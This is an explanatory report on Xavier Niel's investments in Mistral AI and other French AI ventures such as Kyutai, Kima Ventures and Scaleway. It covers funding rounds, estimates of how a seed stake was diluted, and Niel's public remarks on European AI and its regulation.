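# Xavier Niel's investment in Mistral AI and in other French AI startups

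## How did Xavier Niel come to invest in Mistral AI, and what did the money buy?

Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, was one of the first investors in Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. He invested in June 2023 in Mistral's seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Mistral was about four weeks old and, like many startups at that stage, had no product. In September 2026, investors bought new shares at a price that valued the company at more than €21 billion.

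Niel made his name with iliad, the group behind the French broadband and mobile brand Free. *The French Billionaire Who Quietly Amassed a Telecom Empire* (Leins, 2025) recounts that the wider telecoms industry took notice in January 2012, when Free Mobile launched and set off a price war, and that Niel used the same tactic in Italy in 2018. He holds his telecoms interests through several companies, including NJJ Capital and Atlas Investissement. Another family vehicle, Vega, has taken a 16.21% stake in Vodafone for £4.4 billion, according to *Niel family office invests in Vodafone*. He has also funded startups for many years. In February 2010, Niel and the entrepreneur Jérémie Berrebi created Kima Ventures, a fund that makes many small early investments. The Opinions Libres blog post *Le plus grand business angel de France* suggested that Niel was France's biggest business angel (a private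 individual who invests in startups) by number of digital companies funded.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix started Mistral in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2025) gives the month as April, while Mensch said May in remarks reported by Verdict. The three had met as students at two elite Paris schools, École Polytechnique and École Normale Supérieure. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, where he was a lead contributor to Chinchilla, a project on how best to divide a computing budget between a model's size and its training data. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, where they developed the LLaMA language models. LLaMA's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, leaked early in 2023, and outside programmers eagerly adopted them. These details come from *Building With Mistral* (2023), in which Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that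 led the seed round, explained why it invested.

### From a two-page paper to a company

Niel heard a version of the idea for Mistral about a year before the company existed. It came from Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, which Niel had already backed. In the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Samuelian-Werve began telling French computer scientists and investors that Europe was about to miss out on AI as it had missed out on the internet. The two-page paper he pitched to Niel argued for a non-profit AI organisation with support from the French government. *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive*, Fortune's profile of Samuelian-Werve, gives this account but does not record how Niel replied.

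According to SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania*, Mensch told an interviewer that he, Lample and Lacroix began talking in 2022 about how fast generative AI was advancing. In its later account, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, Mistral AI complains that the large technology companies were becoming more closed that year as they made progress.

When Samuelian-Werve joined forces with the three researchers, the group dropped the idea of a non-profit. Fortune gives no reason for the switch, but it was probably money. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute (chips and data centres), and the few people who know how to do it command high pay. A company can sell shares to cover both, whereas a non-profit has to find donors or government funding. Niel still went on to launch a non-profit research laboratory, Kyutai, in Paris in November 2023, with the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé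 and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt (Berthelot and Patel, 2023, *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit*).

Samuelian-Werve, his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin and Cédric O, a former digital minister under Emmanuel Macron, became advisers to Mistral and major shareholders in it. Alan also took shares. Samuelian-Werve then persuaded Lightspeed to lead the first financing. A lead investor usually puts in the most money and agrees the price and terms with the company, so that others can join without negotiating from scratch. Samuelian-Werve also introduced many of the other investors. "Everyone who was in the mix heard about it through him," Paul Murphy of Lightspeed told Fortune.

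Murphy's "everyone" presumably includes Niel, who had invested in Alan, knew Samuelian-Werve through it, and had seen the 2022 paper. Nobody has published the steps between that paper and Niel's cheque. He may have invested because Samuelian-Werve asked, or without being asked. This evidence is not enough to call him an originator of Mistral. He saw an early plan that its authors then changed into something else.

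### The June 2023 round

Mistral announced on 13 June 2023 that it had raised €105 million, which the data firm Dealroom called the largest seed round in European history. People close to the company valued it at €240 million "including the funds raised", according to *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

Mistral's €240 million valuation was post-money, meaning it included the €105 million raised. Subtracting that gives a pre-money valuation of €135 million, which is what the investors judged the company to be worth just before their cash arrived. At that point it consisted of three founders, some advisers and a plan. The new shareholders together received 105/240 of the company, or just under 44%.

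Mistral had very little to value besides its founders. The first employees had started work only days before. *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* (Taylor, 2023) cites a job advertisement that put the team at 12 people, and the company expected to release its first language model early in 2024. The backers were open about paying for the founders' experience. Antoine Moyroud, a partner at Lightspeed, reckoned that 80 to 100 people in the world had the same level of experience. Jonathan Userovici of the venture firm Headline, another seed investor, put the number at perhaps 150 in EIF's *Mistral AI* (2025). Both figures look like informed guesses at best, but both men reasoned that hardly anyone had trained language models at that scale, and that investors could back three of those who had in a single company.

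Mistral planned to spend the money on compute and on hiring more such people. Moyroud made the same point when he called launching an AI startup "quite a capital-intensive game". When Mistral announced its next round six months later, it also opened a test version of its platform to customers.

The investors had different backgrounds and contributed different things. Lightspeed set the price, provided much of the credibility and had some experience with companies that give software away and charge for related services. It argued that business customers would value open models because they feared depending on one supplier and using systems they could not inspect. Headline, La Famiglia, First Minute Capital and LocalGlobe were also venture firms, but they featured less in public accounts of the investment. The European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that puts money into venture funds, backed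 Headline's seed investment.

The French state invested directly through Bpifrance, its investment bank. The Financial Times saw this as a sign of the project's strategic nature. It is hard to see it otherwise, because a former minister was advising the company and the then digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, publicly congratulated it on the day of the announcement.

SiliconANGLE has the longest list of the remaining participants, including several holding companies and investment arms of old European businesses: Motier Ventures, Exor Ventures, Sofina and JCDecaux Holding, from the French outdoor advertising group. Such investors can introduce Mistral to large companies that might buy AI. In the best-documented case, Saadé invested in the seed round as an individual, his shipping group CMA CGM took part in the December 2023 round, and Mistral now features CMA CGM on its website as a customer.

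Schmidt and Niel also invested as individuals. Schmidt had run Google, so his investment also served as an endorsement from the American industry that Mistral meant to challenge. Niel's name carried similar weight in France, and most press reports of the round mentioned it. Beyond that, there is little evidence of what he contributed. He has praised the sales team that Samuelian-Werve built, but no account of the seed round credits Niel himself with finding a customer, recruiting a researcher or setting the terms.

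### How much did Niel put in?

The amount Niel invested is undisclosed. Bloomberg's *France's Mistral AI Raises $113 Million in Big EU Startup Debut* (2023) lists Niel and Saadé among the individual investors but gives no sum for either. The other press reports and company announcements don't give Niel's percentage, and they mention no later sale of his shares and no board seat for him, though Samuelian-Werve has one. The documents French companies file when they issue shares can name the buyers, so they might show the size of his investment.

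Niel apparently did not add to his holding under his own name in three of Mistral's later rounds. He is missing from the investor list that Verdict gave in December 2023, from the one in Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), and from the one in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral AI's announcement of its September 2026 round. The 2026 list names 17 existing investors that bought more shares, including the seed backers Lightspeed, Bpifrance and Headline, as well as Hillspire, Schmidt's family office. The lists don't show whether Niel kept the shares he had, because such announcements leave out existing shareholders who don't buy more.

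Niel may also have backed Mistral through Kima Ventures or New Wave. Fortune calls Kima's managing partner, Jean de La Rochebrochard, a "Mistral investor", which could mean that he invested personally, through Kima or through something else. A speaker biography, RAISE Summit's *Jean de La Rochebrochard*, lists Mistral in Kima's portfolio but gives no date or amount. La Rochebrochard is also a partner at New Wave, a venture firm he co-founded in 2020 with significant backing from Niel, according to StartHere's directory entry *New Wave*. Verdict lists New Wave among Mistral's December 2023 investors.

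So Kima very probably has held Mistral shares, but the seed-round reports name Niel and not Kima. Kima may have invested alongside him, or journalists may have written "Xavier Niel" for money that went in through Kima. Some of Niel's money also seems to have reached Mistral later through New Wave, pooled with other people's. Any estimate of his total interest in the company has to allow for a direct holding and for holdings through Kima and New Wave, but there is no figure for any of them.

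### What a seed investment became

Mistral has raised money four more times. Investors label the rounds after the seed by letter, starting with Series A. The amounts below come from Mistral's lawyers (Orrick, 2026).

| Date | Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €105m | €240m | Lightspeed |
| December 2023 | Series A | €385m | €2bn | Andreessen Horowitz |
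| June 2024 | Series B | €600m (€468m in shares, €132m in debt) | €5.8bn | General Catalyst |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7bn | €11.7bn | ASML |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3bn | €21.3bn | Samsung Electronics |

The Series A valuation comes from the lead investor's lawyers, in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). The 2024 split between shares and debt comes from a Financial Times report, on a page that Saint-Gobain reproduced among its shareholder documents. Mistral gave its 2026 valuation only as "more than €21 billion", but Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts it at €21.3 billion. Samsung, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity led the 2026 round together.

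Between the seed round and September 2026 the valuation of Mistral rose about 89-fold. A seed investor's holding did not. Each time the company issues new shares, the old ones make up a smaller part of the whole, and this fall in an early investor's percentage is dilution. The rule is simple enough to apply by hand:

stake after a round = stake before it × (1 − new shares sold ÷ post-money valuation)

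The size of Niel's investment is unknown, but each €1 million of seed money bought about 0.417% of Mistral (€1 million / €240 million).

| After the round of | Part of the company sold as new shares | Stake left | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | 0.417% | €1.0m |
| December 2023 | 385 ÷ 2,000 = 19.3% | 0.336% | €6.7m |
| June 2024 | 468 ÷ 5,800 = 8.1% | 0.309% | €17.9m |
| September 2025 | 1,700 ÷ 11,700 = 14.5% | 0.264% | €30.9m |
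| September 2026 | 3,000 ÷ 21,300 = 14.1% | 0.227% | €48.4m |

Every €1 million invested at the start and never withdrawn would thus be worth about €48 million. It would be worth about €89 million if dilution had not reduced the percentage held by a little under half. If the €240 million valuation had been pre-money, €1 million would have bought a smaller share, 1/345, which would be worth about €34 million after dilution.

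The calculation includes only €468 million of the 2024 round because the rest was debt, and lenders do not receive shares for a plain loan. Treating the whole €600 million as new shares would lower the final value to about €47 million. Latham & Watkins give no such split for December 2023, so the table treats the full €385 million as payment for shares. If some of it was debt that never turned into shares, the seed investor's final value would be higher by roughly €1.5 million for each €50 million of debt.

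Legal IT Insider's *Year-old LLM vendor Mistral AI raises £510m Series B* reports that Microsoft put €15 million into Mistral in February 2024, to be converted into shares later. Conversion at the June 2024 price would lower the result by only about €0.1 million. aivancity's *Innovation & Competitiveness Through AI* describes the 2025 round as partly a purchase of existing shares. That would leave early investors slightly less diluted, since buying existing shares creates no new ones, but the claim needs better support than one business school's article. The €11.7 billion valuation is consistent with ASML's part in the round. École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025) reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11%, and 1.3 divided by 11.7 is 11.1%.

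Option pools could matter far more. Startups commonly set shares aside for employees, often at the time of a funding round, and this dilutes existing shareholders. Mistral's figures are not public, but if it had, hypothetically, reserved a further 5% of the company at each of the four later rounds, the €48 million would shrink to about €39 million. The example also assumes that the investor never sold a share, and it ignores tax and any special rights that later investors may have secured, such as being paid first if the company is sold at a low price.

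Mistral's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so an early backer who wants to sell has to find a private buyer and cannot count on getting the September 2026 price. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that the company had no discussions under way about a listing.

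## What else has Niel funded in French AI, and through which vehicles?

Niel funds French AI in four ways. Kima Ventures buys small stakes in many young companies. Niel invests under his own name, usually alongside other wealthy individuals. His telecoms group iliad buys chips and data centres and rents computing power to customers through its cloud subsidiary, Scaleway. He also funds institutions that sell no shares, such as the research laboratory Kyutai and the coding school 42. Journalists tend to attribute all of this funding to Niel, so it is easy to count the same money twice. For example, the press has attributed one €100 million gift both to him and to iliad.

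### Kima Ventures

Kima invests about €15 million a year in first funding for more than 120 founders, according to *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe's tech savior* (Walt, 2025). That is roughly €125,000 per founder. NFX's *Investing Profile* of Jean de La Rochebrochard, Kima's managing partner, lists similar figures of 100 new deals a year and a usual cheque of $150,000, mostly to French founders.

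Three people run the fund, which has no office. La Rochebrochard sifts the pitches, takes the video calls and picks the week's investments, which Niel then approves. The fund makes two or three investments a week, so Niel has little time to study each one and must rely heavily on La Rochebrochard, whom he hired in 2015 after one unsolicited email and one meeting.

By mid-2025 Kima had about 1,450 startups in its portfolio and had seeded 17 that reached a valuation of $1 billion, a little over 1%. Walt names three AI companies among its prized picks: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models; H, a Paris company that develops AI agents; and Poolside, which builds models that write software. She doesn't give the dates or amounts of Kima's investments in them.

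Kima's cheques are so small that its presence among a company's shareholders is little evidence of how much the company needed it. At Mistral's seed price, €125,000 would have bought about 0.05% of the company. After dilution, that stake would now be worth about €6 million on paper, or 40% of what Kima spends in a year, so a few such investments can make up for many failures.

### Investments in Niel's own name

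Poolside is also among Niel's reported personal investments. Berthelot and Patel reported in November 2023 that Niel and Saadé, the head of CMA CGM, had both put money into it. As with Mistral, Niel's personal holding and Kima's may be the same investment. Poolside's founders were Americans who chose Paris as their base.

The other well-supported case is Gradium, a startup that some Kyutai researchers launched in 2025. Paquette (2026) reports in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* that it raised €60 million with help from Niel, Saadé and Eric Schmidt. Paquette writes for L'Informé, a French news site in which Niel holds shares.

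### iliad and Scaleway

Niel took iliad private in 2021 and owns 96% of it, so almost all the money the group spends on AI could otherwise have been paid to him. That money comes from phone and broadband subscribers. Torregano (2026), in *Iliad*, argues that the group now focuses less on recruiting subscribers than on earning more from existing ones, to fund its ambitions in cloud and AI.

Scaleway made its first big AI purchase in the third quarter of 2023, buying an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a ready-made cluster of AI chips. Iliad (2023) called it the most powerful "cloud-native" AI supercomputer in Europe, a category that excludes the large scientific machines that governments run. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* put Niel's AI funding that year at €200 million, covering the supercomputer, Kyutai and an annual Scaleway conference. Half went to Kyutai, leaving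 roughly €100 million for the supercomputer and the conference.

In February 2025 iliad set aside €3 billion for AI data centres and open-source AI research in Europe, Walt reports. By August 2026 the group had secured land and electricity at two French sites. The larger is a former power station at Montereau, south-east of Paris, with a grid connection of up to 700 megawatts. But *Data centers IA* (Musset, 2026) reports that iliad might wait up to two and a half years before it can start building. Iliad will share the cost of its data centres. *Iliad expects to surpass full-year cash flow target on Italy rebound* (2025) reports that it sold half of its data-centre business, OpCore, in 2025, and Il Sole 24 Ore names the investment firm InfraVia as its partner there.

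In July 2026 Scaleway acquired Qarnot, a French firm that supplies computing power for engineering and simulation (Telecompaper's *Iliad's Scaleway acquires high-performance computing company Qarnot*). In October Scaleway (2026) announced a supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France, without giving a price or the number of chips. The machine uses AMD chips, which are American designs like Nvidia's, so Scaleway's version of AI sovereignty covers who owns and runs the machines but not the hardware inside them.

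Scaleway's size is hard to judge. Thomas Reynaud, iliad's chief executive, told reporters in August that it was growing by more than 50% a year but declined to disclose its revenue, Euronext reports. Its contracts with Airbus, the French health data platform and the European Commission, listed in iliad's half-year results, are stronger evidence of its scale (Iliad, 2026).

Iliad, the parent company, has the money to be patient. For the first nine months of 2026, it reported service revenue of €7.33 billion, adjusted net profit of €592 million (up 64%) and free cash flow of €1.27 billion (Iliad, 2026). Niel's group also has commercial ties to Mistral through Free's partnership with the startup.

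### Kyutai

Kyutai (2023) announced on 17 November 2023, the day the laboratory opened, that it had "nearly €300 million", including €100 million each from iliad and CMA CGM. The announcement didn't give a sum for Schmidt, and Berthelot and Patel also described his contribution as undisclosed. Walt later put it at €100 million, which is consistent with the total but may have been inferred from it.

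It is also unclear how much of the €300 million Kyutai has received. The launch announcement described the money as already invested, whereas Paquette describes a promise to invest it by 2027. Paquette's version is more plausible because a laboratory that opened with six researchers could hardly have spent that much quickly.

Kyutai practises open science, publishing its methods, code and results as well as its model weights. Its first post described its mission as research that benefits everyone (Kyutai, 2023). In May 2025 it presented Unmute, a system that gives a text-based language model a voice (Kyutai, 2025). Unmute's speech synthesiser starts speaking before the language model has finished writing its answer, which shortens the pause before a reply. Kyutai promised to share the technology within weeks, as it had with all its earlier projects.

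Scaleway, which iliad owns, provides Kyutai's computing power. The launch announcement does not mention whether Kyutai pays for it, but if Kyutai does, part of iliad's gift goes back to iliad.

The laboratory's best-known work is Moshi, a speech system it demonstrated in Paris in July 2024. According to *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor* (Bergen, 2024), Moshi could speak with 70 different emotions and resembled a voice product that OpenAI had promised and then delayed over safety concerns. More importantly, Moshi allowed full duplex conversation, in which both sides can talk at any moment, including to interrupt or murmur agreement, whereas voice assistants usually wait for the user to finish.

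The model can keep up with a live conversation partly because of Mimi, the software that compresses speech for it. Mimi cuts sound into only 12.5 frames a second, so the model has few steps to compute for each second of speech.

Alexandre Défossez, one of Kyutai's founding researchers, called Moshi a world first but a research prototype in Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), because it could neither use outside tools nor reason through a problem. Kyutai has since enabled it to interpret still images, and has begun work on video and on world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. Défossez put the team at 22, including interns. Paquette counted about 30 researchers a few months later.

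Défossez said that Nvidia built its PersonaPlex system on Moshi, and that the speech synthesis in Alibaba's Qwen models and Mistral's speech recognition both reuse Kyutai's technology. The gift was meant to strengthen European AI, but open science makes it impossible to limit the benefits to European companies.

Commercial use has been slower and started with the donors. CMA CGM and the newspaper La Provence use Kyutai's technology to read articles aloud. In June 2026, Défossez had nothing to announce publicly about work with iliad's consumer services. Raby (2026) reports in *Free révèle travailler sur de nouvelles solutions avec Kyutai (Iliad)* that by late November the head of Free, Nicolas Thomas, was talking about new products with Kyutai within weeks or months.

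### Kyutai Transfer and the comparison with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 Kyutai quietly opened a commercial subsidiary, Kyutai Transfer. Paquette, who first reported the news on 2 September, found that the subsidiary's statutes allow it to sell consulting, expertise, training and assistance. It may also create companies or buy stakes in them, provided it respects Kyutai's commitment to open science.

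A Kyutai spokesperson likened the subsidiary to those of the Institut Curie, a French cancer research foundation, and the Linux Foundation. Both are non-profits that earn money from their know-how. She added that Kyutai would keep publishing all its work, including work done with partners. Paquette found the comparison unconvincing because neither institution had billionaires as founders and backers.

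He also asked whether Kyutai was following the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and reorganised in 2025 around a commercial company that could raise capital. Kyutai replied that the two cases were not comparable (Musset, 2026, *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial*).

Kyutai has the stronger argument for now. OpenAI needed outside shareholders to pay for enormous training runs, and it sells access to models whose weights it mostly keeps private. Kyutai Transfer sells advice, and the research stays public. The donors' commitment ends in 2027, so Kyutai's search for income in 2026 is not in itself suspicious.

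The power to take stakes in companies deserves more attention because a charitable project can lead to private shares, as happened with Gradium. Niel, Saadé and Schmidt (or their companies) paid for the Kyutai laboratory, some of its researchers left to start Gradium, and the same three men invested in it. Universities produce companies in much the same way. Any competitor can read what Kyutai published, but that doesn't give them access to the researchers themselves, and the donors were well placed to know which ones to back.

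### Station F and 42

Niel supported startups well before the current AI boom. In 2013 he opened 42, now a network of tuition-free coding schools. In 2017 he opened Station F, a startup campus in a former rail yard in eastern Paris that he bought and spent €250 million converting. Walt reports that it houses about 1,000 startups a year and gets about 11,000 applications. Founders get on-site mentoring from companies such as Google and Apple, and are expected to leave within two years.

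Hugging Face developed at Station F before moving to New York, and Kyutai held its launch at Station F. Beyond such examples, the effect of Station F and 42 on AI is difficult to measure. 42's effect is probably indirect, because a coding school can supply programmers who build products around a model, while the people who design the models tend to have different training. All six of Kyutai's founding researchers, for example, had doctorates.

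### The same three backers

Saadé and Schmidt keep appearing next to Niel.

| Project | Niel | Saadé | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI seed round, €105m (June 2023) | Invested | Invested | Invested |
| Poolside (by November 2023) | Invested; also a Kima holding | Invested | Not named |
| Kyutai, nearly €300m (November 2023) | €100m through iliad | €100m through CMA CGM | Sum undisclosed in 2023 |
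| Gradium, €60m (launched 2025) | Invested | Invested | Invested |

Saadé has an obvious business reason. A CMA CGM spokesperson told Berthelot and Patel that the company planned to use AI in its shipping operations, personnel department and dealings with customers. Schmidt's motives are less clear, though he complained about European regulation at the Kyutai launch. French Tech Journal credits Niel with bringing the group together for Kyutai. There is no comparable account for Poolside or Gradium, so Niel may have recruited the other two each time, or all three may have heard about the same deals.

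### How much of the French wave depended on Niel?

Mistral, the biggest company, depended very little on Niel. American funds led its early rounds and Bpifrance was among the many other investors, so it would very probably have raised its seed money without him. Kima's annual budget equals 0.5% of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in 2026.

The state also started earlier than Niel and committed more money. It launched a national AI strategy in 2018 with €1.5 billion, and President Macron added €500 million in 2023, French Tech Journal reports. Niel's €200 million in 2023 is remarkable for one man and his company when compared with the €500 million the state added that year. But part of his money bought a supercomputer that Scaleway rents out, so it was as much an investment as a contribution to French research.

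France owed a good deal to Google and Meta for the decade of AI experience that neither Niel nor the government could buy in 2023. Meta opened its Paris AI laboratory in 2015. Five of Kyutai's six founding researchers had worked for Meta's AI research division, Google's DeepMind or both, and the sixth, Patrick Pérez, came from the car-parts maker Valeo. Another of the six, Edouard Grave, had co-led LLaMA, the project that two of Mistral's founders came from. The American companies had themselves hired from French public institutions. Hervé Jégou, for example, a former director of Meta's Paris laboratory, had been a researcher at Inria, the national computer science institute.

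Niel's own contribution is clearest at Kyutai. His group gave a third of the money and supplied the computers, and it is hard to see who else in France would have paid leading researchers to publish all their work. Gradium would probably not exist without Kyutai. Public evidence shows that Niel or Kima invested in Poolside, H and Hugging Face, but nothing suggests that any of them would have failed without the money.

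## What has Niel said about Mistral, European AI and its risks?

Since late 2023, Niel has argued publicly that Europe must build its own AI companies and models while the field is young, because it may not get another chance for decades. He has mostly spoken about Europe or France as a whole, and has mentioned Mistral by name less often. His most specific praise for the company was for its sales effort. In his reported remarks, he says very little about the dangers of AI itself.

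### Why Europe has to hurry

Niel has compared AI to internet search. In September 2024 he told Wired that anyone who built a search engine from scratch now would fail: "you cannot win, because you were not there 25 years ago". He feared that if Europe missed AI in the same way, it would become "the nicest place in the world for museums". *French tech mogul Xavier Niel warns that Europe will be reduced to* (Prakash, 2025) quotes these remarks along with a gloomier one from the Financial Times that November, that Europe could become "a very small continent abandoned for a few generations".

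The history of search supports him only in part. Google launched in 1998, when AltaVista and Yahoo already had large audiences, and overtook them with a better way of ranking pages. A latecomer could still win in those early years, but this became nearly impossible once Google had the users, data and advertising income to keep improving. Niel may have had this in mind, since he also told the Financial Times that "there will always be two clever kids somewhere in the world" with a new idea and a garage to work in. His two remarks are consistent if AI in 2024 was still at a stage when newcomers could overtake the leaders.

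Niel said the next two or three years would be crucial, according to Mobile Europe's summary of the interview, *Tech tycoon Niel says Europe's AI start-ups must not 'cash out'*. This suggests he expected that stage to end between late 2026 and late 2027, counting from November 2024.

Niel also expected AI to have "dozens or even hundreds" of winners. This is harder to reconcile with the example of search, where one company took most of the market, because arriving late matters much less if there is room for hundreds of winners. He may have expected a few companies to build the most powerful general models and many others to succeed with products for one industry or language, but he doesn't distinguish between the two in his reported remarks.

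### Engineers, money and founders who hold on

Niel thinks Europe already has the people it needs to build AI. "We know we have the best talent in Europe and in France," he said at the Kyutai launch in November 2023, as quoted by French Tech Journal. A year later he pointed to the engineers and mathematicians coming out of European universities. But most of the founders of Mistral and Kyutai learned to build large models at American companies.

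Niel also told the Financial Times, "I think we can create big things with a few hundred million euros." Mobile Europe put his own spending on French AI at about €500 million by then and reported that he might eventually contribute billions, so he evidently didn't expect AI to stay cheap. La Rochebrochard of Kima Ventures told Bloomberg in January 2025 that Mistral would be "doomed" unless it kept working with fewer people and less compute than its richer competitors.

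Cédric O, the former digital minister who helped start Mistral, is much more worried about money. *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) is the official record of his sworn testimony on 13 May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He told the deputies that a good European team can raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily, but that only investors in the United States and the Middle East can put in the billions a company needs to grow. His example was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had just raised €1 billion in a few weeks for little more than an idea. O guessed that LeCun would need €15 billion next time and saw few Europeans able to provide it.

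O also argued that financial power comes before technological power. Amazon started as an online shop, Google as a search engine and Microsoft as a software company, and each used its profits to overtake older cloud suppliers. Niel's few hundred million could be enough to start a serious company but not to match a rival that spends that much every month. The two men disagree less if Niel was talking only about starting a company, but he did not say so in the remark.

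Niel advised founders to hold on, saying that Europe's prospects depended on whether "the real geniuses" running the best companies avoided selling out or being swallowed up too soon. As a rule of thumb, he said, a startup is probably worth two or three times what a bigger company offers for it. This has some logic, because a buyer who knows the industry rarely offers more than it expects to gain.

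But the advice suits an investor like Niel better than it suits many founders. Suppose a founder can sell a company for €100 million, or keep it with a 40% chance that it will be worth €300 million and a 60% chance that it will be worth nothing. Keeping it is worth €120 million on average. Someone with stakes in more than a thousand startups should take that gamble every time, since the wins will pay for the losses. A founder has only one company and may reasonably prefer the certain €100 million.

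In January 2025 Fortune carried Bloomberg's report that Mistral had discussed partnerships with Meta and Apple, and that venture capitalists were speculating about a takeover. Samuelian-Werve denied that Mistral was a takeover target. Mensch said at Davos that the company was not for sale and was working towards a stock market listing.

By June 2025 Niel was putting more of the blame on European attitudes. "We don't have enough ambition," he told Walt, adding that Europe had too few startups. He wanted entrepreneurs to stop waiting for governments: "It is for us, normal people, to create companies." But he didn't want Europe to copy American working habits. He said paid leave and social benefits help attract talented people, and that France, or Europe, may be the best place to start a company.

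### Why it should matter where a model comes from

Besides making an economic argument for European AI, Niel thinks that European models would be different. He told the Financial Times that European AI startups stand out for their "values", such as privacy and transparency. At the Kyutai launch he said that people would soon use AI throughout their lives and that he wanted models made in Europe and open to others.

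At a Paris conference in February 2025, during the week of the government's AI Action Summit, Niel said that American and Chinese models "are not built with the same kind of life we have in Europe". He didn't want "our kids relying on models that are not created with the same rules", according to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO* (2025).

Wanting AI to follow European rules doesn't by itself justify building European models. The EU's AI Act, which sets obligations according to how risky a system is, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it built the model. If Europeans only wanted American models to follow European rules, they could enforce the law without paying to build rivals. Niel needs a further reason, and there are at least two. A model's behaviour also depends on choices that no law covers, such as which languages and sources its makers favour in training. And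 a government may hesitate to punish a supplier that its hospitals and ministries can't do without.

O made a version of the second argument to the deputies. He thinks that large American companies have shaped Europe's future more than its legislators have in recent years, and that regulation always arrives too late. He believes that without European companies, Europe will have to give up defending its values. Niel comes closest to this argument when he talks about infrastructure. He told Walt that Europe had to invest in hardware and stop relying on American cloud computing. His own company Scaleway is also in the cloud computing business.

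At the same Paris conference as Niel, Mensch made the narrower, financial argument that Europe should own and operate its AI infrastructure so that the profits don't flow back to the big American cloud companies. Schmidt said there that Europe had plenty of ambition and that its problem was "structural", which is close to the opposite of what Niel told Walt four months later.

### What he has said about Mistral itself

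Niel's most specific reported comment on Mistral came in the January 2025 Bloomberg profile of Samuelian-Werve. He said the French are "very good in France at tech, but not always very good at selling", and credited Samuelian-Werve with driving Mistral's early commercial strategy and "creating a team to sell". His focus on sales here differs from his general remarks, in which he describes Europe's main problem as a shortage of founders and ambition.

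The comparison with OpenAI seems to come from journalists. Bloomberg's profile opens with the reporter's judgement that Europe once had several startups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google but now had only Mistral. The headline of Bergen's 2024 article about Kyutai's voice assistant says that Niel "is building a ChatGPT competitor", but those are not his words. In the interviews and speeches described above, Niel is never quoted calling Mistral Europe's OpenAI. He did tell the Financial Times that Europe could compete with the American giants, a broader claim that doesn't depend on any one company.

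### Niel on risk and regulation

Niel talks most about the risk that Europe will fall behind in AI. He also worries about how AI will affect users, particularly their privacy, how transparent the systems are, and which society's habits a model reflects. His reported remarks from November 2023 to June 2025 don't address alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an advanced system or someone using one to make a biological weapon.

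Niel comes closest to addressing AI's larger dangers in *Pourquoi Xavier Niel ne veut pas être*, an interview that Guillaume Erner and Florent Zemmouche published in Le Grand Continent on 12 September 2026. Its introduction says he wants to put AI in schools, rebuild French industry through technology and "refuses to believe" Silicon Valley's prophecies. The phrase is the magazine's, and it doesn't specify which prophecies. Silicon Valley has predicted human extinction, mass unemployment and an age of plenty. Since Niel wants AI in schools, he presumably considers current systems safe enough for children, but we can infer little from that about what he expects of much more powerful ones.

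His support for open models also bears on risk, whether or not he thinks of it that way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can study the model and check claims about it, which fits Niel's emphasis on transparency. But anyone can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. This is a small worry for a speech system like Kyutai's and a larger one for a model that can break into computer networks.

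Niel has sounded friendlier to regulation than many of the people around him. He treats European rules as part of what makes European models worth having, and the remarks reported from these occasions include no call to scrap the AI Act. Schmidt attacked the law on stage with Niel at the Kyutai launch, while the EU was still negotiating it. He called it part of a "weird regulatory structure, which makes no sense" and said France would win "if Brussels is kept under some level of control", then apologised for being an obnoxious American. While running Google, he had quarrelled with European regulators for years over competition law and a proposed tax to compensate French media. Niel was Schmidt's host and co-funder, but that doesn't show he agreed.

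O was closer to the AI Act. According to the chairman of the parliamentary inquiry, he advised Mistral on public affairs, or dealings with governments and lawmakers, from April 2023 until February 2024, and held his shares through his consulting firm. The EU was finishing the Act in those months, so it was very probably a large part of his job. O told the deputies that he was not speaking for Mistral. He doesn't reject regulation in principle and accepts that elected governments should set limits for entrepreneurs, but he thinks Europe can't regulate its way to independence.

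### Mensch and the "marketing of fear"

Mensch has gone much further than Niel. In June 2026, he accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear", as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation to stop others from catching up and to entrench monopolies. On 15 September, Mistral again accused some companies of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026).

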